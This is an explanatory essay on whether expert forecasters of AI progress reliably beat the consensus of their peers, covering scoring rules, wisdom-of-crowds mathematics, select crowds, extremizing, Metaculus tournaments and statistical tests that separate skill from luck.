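# Can expert forecasters of AI progress consistently beat the average forecast of their peers?

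## What counts as beating the average forecast

AI forecasting means making dated, checkable predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, how much money their makers will earn and how people will use them. Researchers collect such predictions from AI specialists, from people with a record of accurate forecasting and from the general public. They usually summarize each group's answers with the mean or median, which they treat as a single forecast called the consensus forecast. Some individuals and groups have a reputation for beating the consensus, but whether they deserve it depends partly on what "beating" means.

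AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In one question, respondents forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on FrontierMath by 31 December 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) made up of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), respondents saw sample problems, the opinions of three Fields medallists and the best scores so far. When the survey opened on 30 November 2024, the best score was 2%. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced a model called o3 with a reported score of 24%. The survey stayed open until 20 January 2025.

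The median answer was 40%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark. A separate group of 22 forecasters answered the same question on the forecasting website Metaculus, and their latest combined estimate was 42.4%.

The survey's pooled median was nearly perfect, but many individual forecasts were far off. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the median before the o3 announcement was about 30 points too low and the median after it was about 10 points too high, so the pooled median fell between them. A respondent who forecast 45% would have missed by 4.3 points. At least half of the early respondents missed by about 30 points or more, and at least half of the later ones by about 10 or more, so she would have done better than most of the other respondents. Her error would still have been about six times that of the pooled median.

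She therefore beat the average peer, meaning a forecaster with the typical score in the group, but lost to the consensus forecast. People who praise a forecaster for "beating the crowd" often claim a win over the consensus when they only have evidence that the forecaster beat the average peer.

### How scoring works

Distance from the right answer is a crude measure because it ignores how sure the forecaster was. Most forecasting studies use probabilities instead. The FrontierMath question becomes "Will the best score exceed 40%?", and a scoring rule converts each forecaster's probability into a score once the answer is known.

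The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better here. Giving the true outcome 100% scores 0, 80% scores −0.22, and 0% scores minus infinity. For a question with a numerical answer, the rule uses the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value, so a narrow range around the right number scores higher than a wide one. Added confidence can lower the score much more when the forecaster is wrong than it raises the score when she is right. In an example from Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster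 who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses another 2.3 if she is wrong.

Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she really believes. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a website awarded points equal to the probability placed on the true outcome. A forecaster who knows that a die is fair believes there is a 17% chance of a six. As Metaculus shows, she would average 0.72 points per roll by reporting 17% and 0.80 by claiming 5%.

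A raw score means little by itself. In a tournament that Metaculus ran in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes/no questions resolved "No". Someone who knew only that and answered 20% to every question would have averaged a Brier score of 0.16. This looks respectable next to the 0.25 they would get by always answering 50%, but it takes no knowledge of any particular question.

That person would also have had perfect calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Calibration is worth having, but it is no proof of insight. The 2025 survey offers a rough check on it, since respondents could add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of those ranges did. For the combined revenue of three AI companies, only 57.7% did. (Strictly, these figures describe many people on one question, whereas calibration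 proper describes one forecaster over many questions.)

Because some questions are harder than others, Metaculus compares forecasters with each other. The peer score is a forecaster's logarithmic score minus the average logarithmic score of everyone else on the same question, multiplied by 100. A score of zero means average accuracy. A forecaster can have a good peer score and still lose to the consensus. In an invented example of this, four people forecast three yes/no questions, all of which resolve "Yes".

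| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.160 | −0.511 |
| Ben | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.230 | −0.646 |
| Chloe | 20% | 90% | 80% | 0.230 | −0.646 |
| Dev | 80% | 20% | 90% | 0.230 | −0.646 |
| Median of Ben, Chloe and Dev | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.040 | −0.223 |

Ana beats each of her three peers under either scoring rule, and her peer score is +13.5. The median of their forecasts would score +42.3 against them. Using the mean (63%) instead of the median narrows the gap, but Ana still loses, with a Brier score of 0.160 against the mean's 0.134. Ben, Chloe and Dev each make one bad mistake, but on different questions, so the consensus forecast avoids all three.

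The same gap appears in real data. Metaculus reports that its consensus forecast, a median that gives recent predictions more weight, has an average peer score of 12.9. A forecaster who averages 8 does better than the average peer but worse than the consensus that Metaculus displays. She could have earned a positive score by copying that consensus, which is why many Metaculus tournaments hide it for an initial period. A positive peer score is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the forecaster made her predictions without seeing the consensus.

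Few people meet the higher standard. The Metaculus consensus has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016, so at most nine forecasters finished above it in any period. An older Metaculus tournament score compared each forecaster directly with the group, by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the forecaster's probability to the group's median. In Metaculus' example, a forecaster who says 80% when the median is 40% earns the logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, if the event happens.

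A forecaster's peer score also depends on who else is forecasting. In the spring of 2026, the best human in a Metaculus tournament averaged a peer score of 25.3, but most of the other entrants were AI forecasting programs. The 25.3 and the 12.9 above are measured against different averages, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

### What "systematically" requires

Somebody beats the average forecast on almost every question, so the test is whether the same person or group does it reliably. That takes many resolved questions (questions whose answers are now known). Suppose a class of events happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected lead is 0.01 Brier points per question, but the gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. Her expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after roughly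 340 independent questions.

The 2025 survey included eleven forecasts, one of which never resolved because OpenAI dropped the risk category it concerned. The other ten provide less evidence than ten independent forecasts would, since Binksmith and colleagues found that answers to most of the questions were correlated. In a year of fast progress, a respondent who expected fast progress in every area scores well on several questions for what is really one correct guess. For this reason, Metaculus gives less weight to questions whose outcomes are likely to be correlated.

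Forecasters who answer few questions can also have misleadingly high average scores. In the spring 2026 tournament, one program answered 51 of the 297 questions, and its average score would have placed it in the top five. Metaculus ranks by total score, so the program finished 41st, and Metaculus said that entrants like it may just have been lucky.

Forecasters must commit to their numbers in advance, and the organisers must commit to their rules for settling the questions. Such rules can be hard to stick to. One survey question was whether OpenAI would rate a model as "High" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rating system. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would therefore resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's later account of the results lists it as a "Yes". The median forecast had been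 30%, so resolving the question as "Yes" helped everyone who had given a higher probability.

A fair contest also gives everyone the same questions and similar information. The survey's leaderboard combines 138 people who answered before o3 with 275 who answered after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. The later group knew that the best reported FrontierMath score had jumped from 2% to 24%, so their advantage on that question isn't evidence of better judgement. Every question was optional, and *Scoring Rules*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, notes that scores are hard to compare when some people may have chosen easier questions.

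Timing can also put an individual forecaster at a disadvantage. Metaculus normally averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, and the consensus changes as members update their forecasts. Someone who forecasts once and leaves is therefore compared with a consensus that reflects months of later news. A "spot" score removes that disadvantage by comparing forecasts at a single moment.

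Finally, the comparison has to match individuals with individuals, or averages with averages. There is a well-known claim that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* traces it to a comparison between the best method of combining the forecasters' answers and a prediction market (where people bet on outcomes) among the analysts. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well, so a good part of the 30% margin came from the method of combining forecasts.

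If an advantage remains after all this, it still has to recur on new questions, because in a large enough group of forecasters, someone will always do well by chance.

### Who the forecasters are

The word "superforecaster" refers to a track record. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, apply it to people who finished in the top 2% in some year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or who did very well on the public site Good Judgment Open. The questions in both were mostly about geopolitics. The IARPA tournament met several of the conditions above, because participants forecast the same events and the organisers set the criteria beforehand, as *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) explains. The tournament could not show whether skill at forecasting elections and wars carries over to AI benchmarks. The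 panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs and usually calls LEAP, includes 60 superforecasters.

LEAP selects its domain experts by professional standing. The institute invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, staff of leading AI companies, and researchers at policy organisations, and it let invitees recommend others. In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The respondents differed somewhat from the people invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The institute reweights the answers to correct for these differences and reports that the results barely change.

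Nothing in this selection tests forecasting ability. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, raised this problem early, citing a long study of political predictions in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. It also noted, as a reason for hope, that AI performance in several areas had followed fairly regular trends that experts could use.

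The 421 people in the 2025 survey were self-selected and came mostly through AI Digest's Twitter account, mailing list and personal networks. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030. This group already follows AI closely and expects a lot from it, so a forecaster who beats its average forecast might not beat that of LEAP's economists.

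LEAP's public sample has about 1,400 members. The institute weighted their answers to match the US population. It recruited the members largely from people who had worked hard in its earlier online studies, so they are more practised than a random sample would be.

LEAP rewards accuracy using proper scoring rules, but its groups do not put in equal effort. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. If superforecasters prove more accurate, the extra time may explain some of the difference.

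## Why the average is hard to beat, and when a smaller group does better

In the invented example above, the mean of Ben's, Chloe's and Dev's forecasts scored better than any of the three. Part of that result was guaranteed, because under squared error the mean of a group's forecasts can never score worse than its members do on average.

To see why, call one person's forecast x, the group's mean m and the outcome y. Her error, x − y, is her distance from the mean (x − m) plus the mean's distance from the truth (m − y). Squaring gives

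(x − y)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

Now average both sides over everyone in the group. The middle term vanishes, because the members' distances from their own mean add up to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

squared error of the mean = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The variance of the forecasts is never negative, so the mean forecast always scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average. For a given average error, the mean's advantage grows as the forecasters disagree more. The identity also applies to probabilities scored with the Brier score, which is a squared error. Ben, Chloe and Dev had an average Brier score of 0.230 and their forecasts had a variance of 0.096, so their mean forecast scored 0.230 − 0.096 = 0.134.

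The logarithmic score has a matching inequality:

log of the average probability ≥ average of the log probabilities

It holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so lowering a probability reduces its log score by more than raising it by the same amount increases it. Suppose two people give the true outcome probabilities of 90% and 30%. Their log scores are −0.105 and −1.204, which average −0.655. The mean of their probabilities, 60%, scores higher, at −0.511. So someone who submits the mean of everyone else's current probabilities can't earn a negative peer score at that moment, whatever the outcome.

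Neither result covers the median, which many forecasting sites use. If three people forecast 0, 0 and 90 and the answer is 80, the median misses by 80, while the three forecasters miss by 57 on average. But the median is always at least as accurate as half of the group, because anyone whose forecast is at the median, or on the other side of it from the truth, misses by at least as much.

The mean forecast can beat a group's average score even when most of the group beats the mean. Suppose four people correctly forecast 10 and a fifth forecasts 100. The mean is 28, so four of the five beat it. Under squared error, the mean still scores better than the group does on average, because the fifth person's error is so large.

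### Two invented crowds, two real outcomes

Two results from the 2025 AI Digest survey show how much the quality of the consensus can vary. The FrontierMath score was 40.7%, and the best score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking challenges, was 82% according to Epoch AI. The forecasts below are invented.

| | FrontierMath | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts (%) | 20, 30, 40, 55, 70 | 45, 55, 62, 70, 85 |
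| Outcome (%) | 40.7 | 82 |
| Mean forecast (%) | 43 | 63.4 |
| Average squared error | 321.3 | 530.2 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 316.0 | 184.2 |
| Squared error of the mean | 5.3 | 346.0 |
| People who beat the mean | 1 | 2 |

In the FrontierMath crowd, three people forecast too low and two forecast too high. Their errors nearly cancel, so the mean misses by 2.3 points, and only the person who said 40 does better.

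In the Cybench crowd, four of the five forecasts are too low. The mean forecast's squared error is about a third lower than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, but the mean is still 18.6 points too low. The forecasters who said 70 and 85 both beat it.

To beat the mean, a forecast has to fall between the mean and the point equally far on the other side of the true score. For FrontierMath, that is a 4.6-point range, from 38.4 to 43. For Cybench, the range covers everything above 63.4, so any forecast more optimistic than the average beat it, even if it wasn't a good estimate of the score.

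Psychologists say two forecasts "bracket" the truth when one is too high and the other too low. Six of the ten possible pairs in the FrontierMath crowd bracket the truth, compared with four of ten for Cybench. When a pair doesn't, the average of the two forecasts misses by as much as the two do on average, so combining them gains nothing on that measure.

Many people underrate this effect. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012) asked 96 adults about a committee of five who predicted film attendance. The members' typical errors were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. Asked how far off the average of all five forecasts would be, 67 of the 96 said 30. That would be correct only if all five always erred in the same direction. When some forecasts are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel and the average is more accurate.

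### What averaging can't remove

A simple model separates the errors that averaging cancels from those that remain. Suppose everyone in a group has the same bias, b. Each person also makes an individual error that averages zero over many questions and has variance s². Any two people's individual errors have correlation r, because people learn from the same news and other sources.

One forecaster's expected squared error is b² + s². Averaging n people leaves b untouched. The variance of their mean error comes from n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by n². The mean's expected squared error is therefore

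b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The next table gives typical errors, in percentage points, when s is 20. (They are the square roots of the expected squared errors.)

| Shared bias b | Correlation r | One forecaster | Mean of 5 | Mean of 25 | Mean of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 18.6 |

The term s²(1 − r)/n in the formula is the individual noise left in the average, and it shrinks as the number of forecasters, n, grows. Averaging removes most of this noise, but a single forecaster's prediction contains all of her own. If forecasters' errors were independent and unbiased, her typical error would have to be one fifth of a typical peer's just to match the average of 25 forecasts.

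The term rs² covers mistakes that forecasters share on one question but that change direction from one question to the next. A sudden shortage of computer chips might make everyone's forecast too optimistic on one question, and an unexpected discovery might make everyone's forecast too pessimistic on another. Adding forecasters doesn't reduce these mistakes. A forecaster can do better only if she has evidence or a way of thinking that the others lack. With r at 0.3 and a very large group, she still has to cut her typical error by nearly half, from 20 to below 11.

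The shared bias b is much easier to exploit, provided she knows its direction. In the last row of the table, she could take the mean of 1,000 people, add or subtract 15 points, and reduce the typical error from 18.6 to 11.0 without knowing anything about the particular question. Even without copying the consensus, she could beat it if her typical error were about a quarter smaller than her peers'.

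This is also why a win over a biased consensus is hard to interpret. A forecaster who worked out that her peers were too cautious would have beaten the Cybench crowd, but so would one who is optimistic about everything. One question isn't enough to tell these two apart, or to tell b from a mistake that the group will make only once.

The same reasoning applies to one person's repeated guesses. According to *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016), averaging two guesses from the same person improves accuracy, but by less than averaging guesses from two people. In the model, a person's second guess has most of the same bias as the first, and the errors in the two guesses are likely to be highly correlated.

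### When a smaller group does better

Even if some forecasters are better than others, it is hard to know in advance which one to follow. Mannes and colleagues describe an economist who was the most accurate of about 50 on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in late 2005. For the first half of 2006, he ranked 34th on economic growth and 32nd on inflation.

Their alternative is to rank people by past accuracy and average the top few, which they later called a "select crowd". They tested it on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 forecasts that professional economists made of six US economic indicators between 1969 and 2009. The average of the top three to six people consistently beat the person with the best past record and did at least as well as the average of everyone. The rule of thumb of averaging the top five came from their later paper, *The wisdom of select crowds*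 (2014).

A small group can be enough because most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few people. By the formula, with no shared bias, s at 20 and r at 0.3, the mean of 25 people has a typical error of 11.5 points. If the best five have individual errors 15% smaller, so that s is 17, their mean has a typical error of 11.3 points, slightly better than that of all 25.

The advantage disappears if the chosen five think too much alike. Raising r to 0.5 among them increases their typical error to 13.2. A group chosen for its record on AI questions could easily have this problem, since the top scorers might all have been optimists in a year of fast progress.

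Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, dealt with overlap by measuring what each forecaster adds to the group. They computed the group's score on past questions with and without that forecaster, and called the average difference the forecaster's "contribution". They dropped everyone whose contribution was negative and weighted the rest in proportion to their contributions. Forecasters contribute the most by being right when most of the others are wrong.

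Their first test scored volunteers' forecasts of 104 current events on a scale from 0 to 100, where always answering 50% earns 75. Of the 420 people who answered at least ten questions, 220 made positive contributions on average.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain mean of all 420 | 83.7 |
| Plain mean of the 220 positive contributors | 86.5 |
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.3 |
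| All 420, weighted by their own past scores | 77.4 |
| Top 220, weighted by their own past scores | 80.1 |

Contribution weighting closed about 28% of the gap between the plain mean and a perfect score, though the gain was only 7% under a logarithmic scoring rule. The weights for each event drew on all the other events, including some that came later. A fairer test used 90 new events, with weights based only on questions that had already resolved. The weighted forecast beat the plain mean on 71 of them, although it did worse on the economic questions.

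Weighting people by their own past scores produced less accurate forecasts than ignoring their records. This seems to conflict with the success of select crowds, which also rely on past accuracy. Budescu and Chen point out that forecasts are highly correlated, so on many questions nearly everyone does well or nearly everyone does badly, and a person's raw score is a poor measure of her skill. The volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so some high scorers may have picked easy ones. In the laboratory studies that Mannes and colleagues used, people answered complete sets of questions.

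A second test used European economists' inflation forecasts. The plain mean left room for improvement, scoring 57.9 when spreading the probability evenly over all the options would have scored 57.2. Among 76 economists with at least ten forecasts, Budescu and Chen identified 20 who scored above that even-spread baseline and made positive contributions. Those 20 averaged 60.8. Some individuals seem to have beaten the consensus, although the researchers sorted them using the same results and not everyone forecast in the same quarters.

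Another 15 of the 76 scored only 51.0 on average, worse than the uninformed baseline, but they improved the group's forecast because their errors offset other people's. Forecasters who have no chance of beating the consensus can therefore still improve it.

### Why simple averages survive

Economists have combined forecasts for decades and have found simple averages hard to improve on. *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) cites a study of the European survey by Genre, Kenny, Meyler and Timmermann. In that study, the simple average beat many other methods for economic growth and unemployment but not for inflation, and no method was consistently best across variables and time horizons.

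Ideal weights depend on how accurate each person is and how closely each pair's errors move together. For 50 forecasters, that means estimating 1,225 pairwise correlations. Budescu and Chen's European data covered 52 quarters. With so little history, a complicated formula can easily give a lot of weight to someone who was lucky. Equal weights don't reflect real differences in skill, but they avoid this mistake.

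Olsson and Loveday compared ten selection methods with the plain average in 30 trials, using forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment in the US and Europe. A ratio below 1 in this table means the smaller or weighted group had a lower average squared error than the whole crowd.

| Method | Average ratio | Trials in which it beat the whole crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Best past forecasters, full history | 1.01 | 73% |
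| Best past forecasters, last four quarters | 0.84 | 87% |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 0.89 | 90% |
| Positive contributors, weighted | 0.96 | 87% |
| Weighted contributors, size tuned on past data | 1.22 | 80% |
| Start with everyone, remove people one at a time | 0.74 | 90% |

Selection often helped, but finer weighting usually didn't. The weighted group with a tuned size beat the whole crowd in most trials but did 22% worse on average, because it sometimes failed badly. The method in the last row repeatedly drops the person whose removal most improves the group's past accuracy. Its groups averaged about ten people, while ranking by past accuracy produced groups of two or three.

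These results probably overstate how well the selection methods work. Olsson and Loveday found that using only the previous quarter's results worked best, then used that approach for their main results, except when comparing different histories for ranked forecasters. The 30 trials also involve the same few variables and many of the same forecasters, so they amount to fewer than 30 independent tests.

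In their data, the whole crowd beat the average forecaster in all 30 trials but beat a randomly chosen forecaster in only 16. This could happen if a few very poor forecasters raised the average error while most people were fairly close to the crowd. Someone picked at random had a nearly even chance of finishing ahead of the consensus in a single trial, so beating the consensus once is weak evidence of skill.

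### Extremizing

Extremizing moves a group's combined probability further from 50% without changing who is in the group. Suppose five forecasters start at even odds, and each finds a different, independent clue favouring "Yes" by 7 to 3. Each says 70%, so their mean is also 70%. Someone who had all five clues would multiply the odds together and say 98.6%. The mean is too cautious because each person rightly allows for not knowing what the others know.

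But if all five had found the same clue, 70% would be the right answer. How far to extremize depends on how much the group's evidence overlaps, and the probabilities alone don't show that.

A common way to make a group's average forecast more extreme is to raise its odds to a fixed power. With a power of 2, a 70% forecast goes from odds of 7 to 3 to odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. The Brier score improves from 0.09 to 0.02 if the event happens and worsens from 0.49 to 0.71 if it doesn't. This improves the average score only if events that the group rates at 70% happen more than 77% of the time.

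Metaculus produced a forecast called the Metaculus Prediction, which combined extremizing with giving more weight to people with better records. In May 2023, Metaculus compared this forecast with the plain community median on resolved AI questions. For numerical questions it used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. Lower is better for both scores.

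| | 64 yes/no questions (Brier) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The more elaborate method had a 12% lower error on yes/no questions and a 7% higher error on numerical questions. A member of the Metaculus team said in the comments that the community median had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst, and that extremizing had increased that overconfidence. The gain on yes/no questions is also uncertain. In a simulation by Metaculus, a perfectly calibrated community forecast on those 64 questions would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

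The consensus was also less accurate on AI than on other subjects. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* gives the community's Brier score as 0.210 on AI questions and 0.127 on all yes/no questions. Some of that difference may exist because the AI questions were harder, which would hurt a rival forecaster too. But if part of it comes from a bias that forecasters share, there is more room to beat the consensus on AI than on most subjects.

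### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

Some of those AI questions came from an early tournament, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), which ran from December 2020 to May 2023 with a $50,000 prize pool. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned the forecasts. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of AI papers and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Some were due to resolve within about six months and others after more than six years.

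Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed had an average log score of 0.70, where spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The site's average for all numerical questions was 2.17, but this comparison is harsh on the tournament forecasts because many of the questions closed a year or more before they resolved.

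Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts. Each question had between about 25 and 100 participants, and Prieto suggested that adding people to groups that large brings little further benefit. In the model above, with s at 20, r at 0.3 and no shared bias, going from 25 people to 100 reduces the typical error only from 11.5 to 11.1 points, too little to notice in 69 questions.

He also found no decline in accuracy as the gap between closing and resolution grew, but he could have missed a large one. His 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to +0.002 points per day. Over a year, the lower end would mean a loss of about 0.7 points, which is as large as the average score.

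Prieto found that the consensus had no overall tendency to be too high or too low across all the questions. Within categories, it was too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and paper counts. It expected a top score of about 58.9 on an image-recognition benchmark called COCO in January 2022, and the actual score was 63.3. For the year ending that month, it expected about 9,600 papers on natural language processing, and researchers published about 8,100. A forecaster who expected faster progress on everything would have done better than the consensus on the first question and worse on the second.

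Some large misses were not lasting biases of the kind that b represents. The consensus forecast for graphics cards' performance per dollar in January 2022 was about three times the actual figure. Prieto blamed a price spike caused by supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. A forecaster who lowered all her later estimates of computing power in response would have been correcting for an event that was unlikely to recur. The benchmark errors may not have lasted either, because most of the questions resolved before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and forecasters could learn from having been too cautious.

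Metaculus had run an earlier AI series in late 2019 and early 2020 with a more select group of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto calculated an average log score of 1.77 for them on numerical questions, compared with 0.70 in the later tournament. However, only 11 of the earlier numerical questions had resolved, and the later tournament used different ones, so the select group may have had easier questions.

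## How to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one

A forecaster can also top a leaderboard through luck alone. The leaderboard of the 2025 AI Digest survey lists 413 people. Suppose they are all equally skilled and each answers seven independent questions, with an even chance of landing in the better-scoring half on each one. The chance of landing there on all seven is 1 in 128, so about three people (413/128) would do so. About 23 more would miss on just one question, so about 26 would finish in the better half at least six times out of seven.

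The chance that a forecaster chosen beforehand will have a perfect record is below 1%, but the chance that at least one of the 413 will have one is about 96%. Someone who hears of a forecaster because of her record should use the second figure.

Real forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent, because a single new model can raise the best scores on several benchmarks at once. This dependence makes it more common for a forecaster to lead through luck.

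Suppose a forecaster's result on each question is L + e. L is the same for every question and measures how well her general outlook, such as an expectation of fast progress, suits that year. The other term, e, is luck, drawn separately for each question. If L and e follow the same bell curve centered on zero, her results on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5. She lands in the better half on all seven questions when every e is greater than −L. The chance of this is one in eight, because −L must be the smallest of eight numbers drawn from the same distribution.

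| Expected number of people out of 413 | Independent questions | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In the better half on all seven | 3 | 52 |
| In the better half on at least six | 26 | 103 |

None of those 52 people is more skilled than the rest. They had the right outlook for that year, and the same outlook could put them near the bottom in a year of slow progress.

### Tests for lasting skill

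Luck doesn't carry over to new questions, so one test is to rank everyone on one set of questions, rank them again on another, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In a group of 413 people who differ only in luck, the correlation would rarely be more than 0.1 from zero.

If both sets of questions come from the same year of fast AI progress, forecasters who tend to predict fast progress will do well on both, and the correlation will be positive even if nobody has any skill. Questions from different years make a fairer test. A few very bad forecasters can also produce a positive correlation by finishing last both times, so the test is worth repeating on the better forecasters alone.

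The correlation also predicts how far the leaders will fall back. Top scorers are usually both good and lucky, and they can't count on the same luck again. If average scores on two sets of questions have a correlation of 0.4, forecasters who finished two standard deviations above average on one set will typically finish about 0.8 standard deviations above average on the other. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. With a correlation of zero, the leaders would fall back to average.

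Another test needs only one set of results. Researchers randomly reassign the actual forecasts among the same people and record the best simulated forecaster's score. They repeat this many times to find the range of winning scores that luck alone would produce. A real winner whose score falls within that range may have no special ability.

### Luck among professional economists

D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, ran this simulation on data from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The data covered 309 people who forecast economic output and inflation for the current quarter and a year ahead between 1968 and 2009. The average participant stayed for about 20 forecasts.

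Some quarters are harder to forecast than others, so each person's score is their squared error divided by the average squared error for that quarter. A score of 2 means twice the average squared error, and lower is better. The errors were then shuffled within each quarter 1,000 times, without changing which quarters each person had taken part in.

When the test included everyone, luck could explain the leaders' scores. For current-quarter output, the forecaster who did better than 95% of the others scored 0.249, and someone in that position would usually score between 0.156 and 0.326 by luck alone. But many people had made only a few forecasts, so the researchers repeated the test on those with at least ten, and then again without the worst-scoring fifth of that group.

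| | Best score, at least ten forecasts | Range from luck | Best score, worst fifth removed | Range from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, current quarter | 0.321 | 0.255–0.482 | 0.405 | 0.320–0.560 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.232 | 0.243–0.455 | 0.337 | 0.301–0.545 |
| Output, a year ahead | 0.321 | 0.327–0.511 | 0.436 | 0.417–0.617 |
| Inflation, a year ahead | 0.408 | 0.330–0.529 | 0.438 | 0.389–0.612 |

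Among people with at least ten forecasts, the best forecaster beat the range expected from luck in two of the four cases, but in none of them after the worst fifth were excluded.

A few terrible forecasters can make everyone else look skilled. If nine people have a squared error of 1 and a tenth has 31, the average is 4 and the nine each score 0.25. When the simulation shuffles the errors, it assigns the huge one to different people in different quarters, so few simulated forecasters avoid it for long. The real forecasters who keep avoiding it then look better than they could by luck. D'Agostino and colleagues concluded that most participants had about equal ability and that a sizeable minority were much worse.

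That conclusion may be too strong. In the same results, even without the worst fifth, the person a quarter of the way down the ranking did better than the luck range in all four cases. For current-quarter output, that person scored 0.728, against a range of 0.805 to 0.863. Modest differences in skill could explain this, but so could runs of related errors. Someone too gloomy about the economy in one quarter may well be too gloomy in the next, and shuffling breaks up those runs.

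In *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, Hounyo and Lahiri (2023) changed the simulation to allow for errors correlated between people and over time. They found convincing evidence that some participants in the same survey really were better forecasters.

Skill also shows up more clearly when people forecast probabilities. In *Are Some Forecasters' Probability Assessments of Macro Variables Better Than Those of Others?*, Clements (2020) applied the original test to both kinds of forecast in the survey. For single-number forecasts of output growth, luck could explain the best forecaster's score at all four horizons he examined. When forecasters spread probabilities over several ranges, those near the top did better than luck could explain at horizons of one and two quarters. Clements suggests this is because economists can draw on widely published single-number forecasts but have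 to work out probabilities themselves. If he is right, contests that ask for probabilities should separate forecasters better than contests that ask for a single number.

Even a forecaster with real skill may not keep her lead when conditions change. Rich and Tracy (2021), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, studied the European Central Bank's equivalent survey and found that some participants did relatively well in calm periods and others in volatile ones.

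### The Good Judgment Project

The strongest evidence of lasting skill comes from the IARPA tournament, in which the Good Judgment Project was one of five competing university-based groups. After the first year, the project put its superforecasters (the top 2%) into five elite teams.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined 743 of the project's other participants, who had taken part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions. On average, they attempted 121 of the tournament's 199 questions. Because some questions were harder than others, the researchers measured each score in standard deviations from the average score on that question.

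People who did well on some questions tended to do well on others. Mellers and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, which was 0.88. That is roughly the correlation they could expect between people's average scores on these questions and on a similar set of the same size. If the differences in people's scores had been mostly luck, alpha would have been close to zero.

The differences also appeared early. When the first 25 questions had closed, participants had attempted about 15 of them on average. Mellers and colleagues then picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and tracked both groups through the rest of the tournament. The gap between them averaged 0.54 standard deviations and lasted the full two years.

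Part of that gap comes from the worst forecasters. Over the whole tournament, the best participant was 0.57 standard deviations better than average, and the worst was 1.32 standard deviations worse. As in the economists' survey, the largest differences from the average were among the poor forecasters, and it is easier to identify forecasters to ignore than to find one who beats the consensus.

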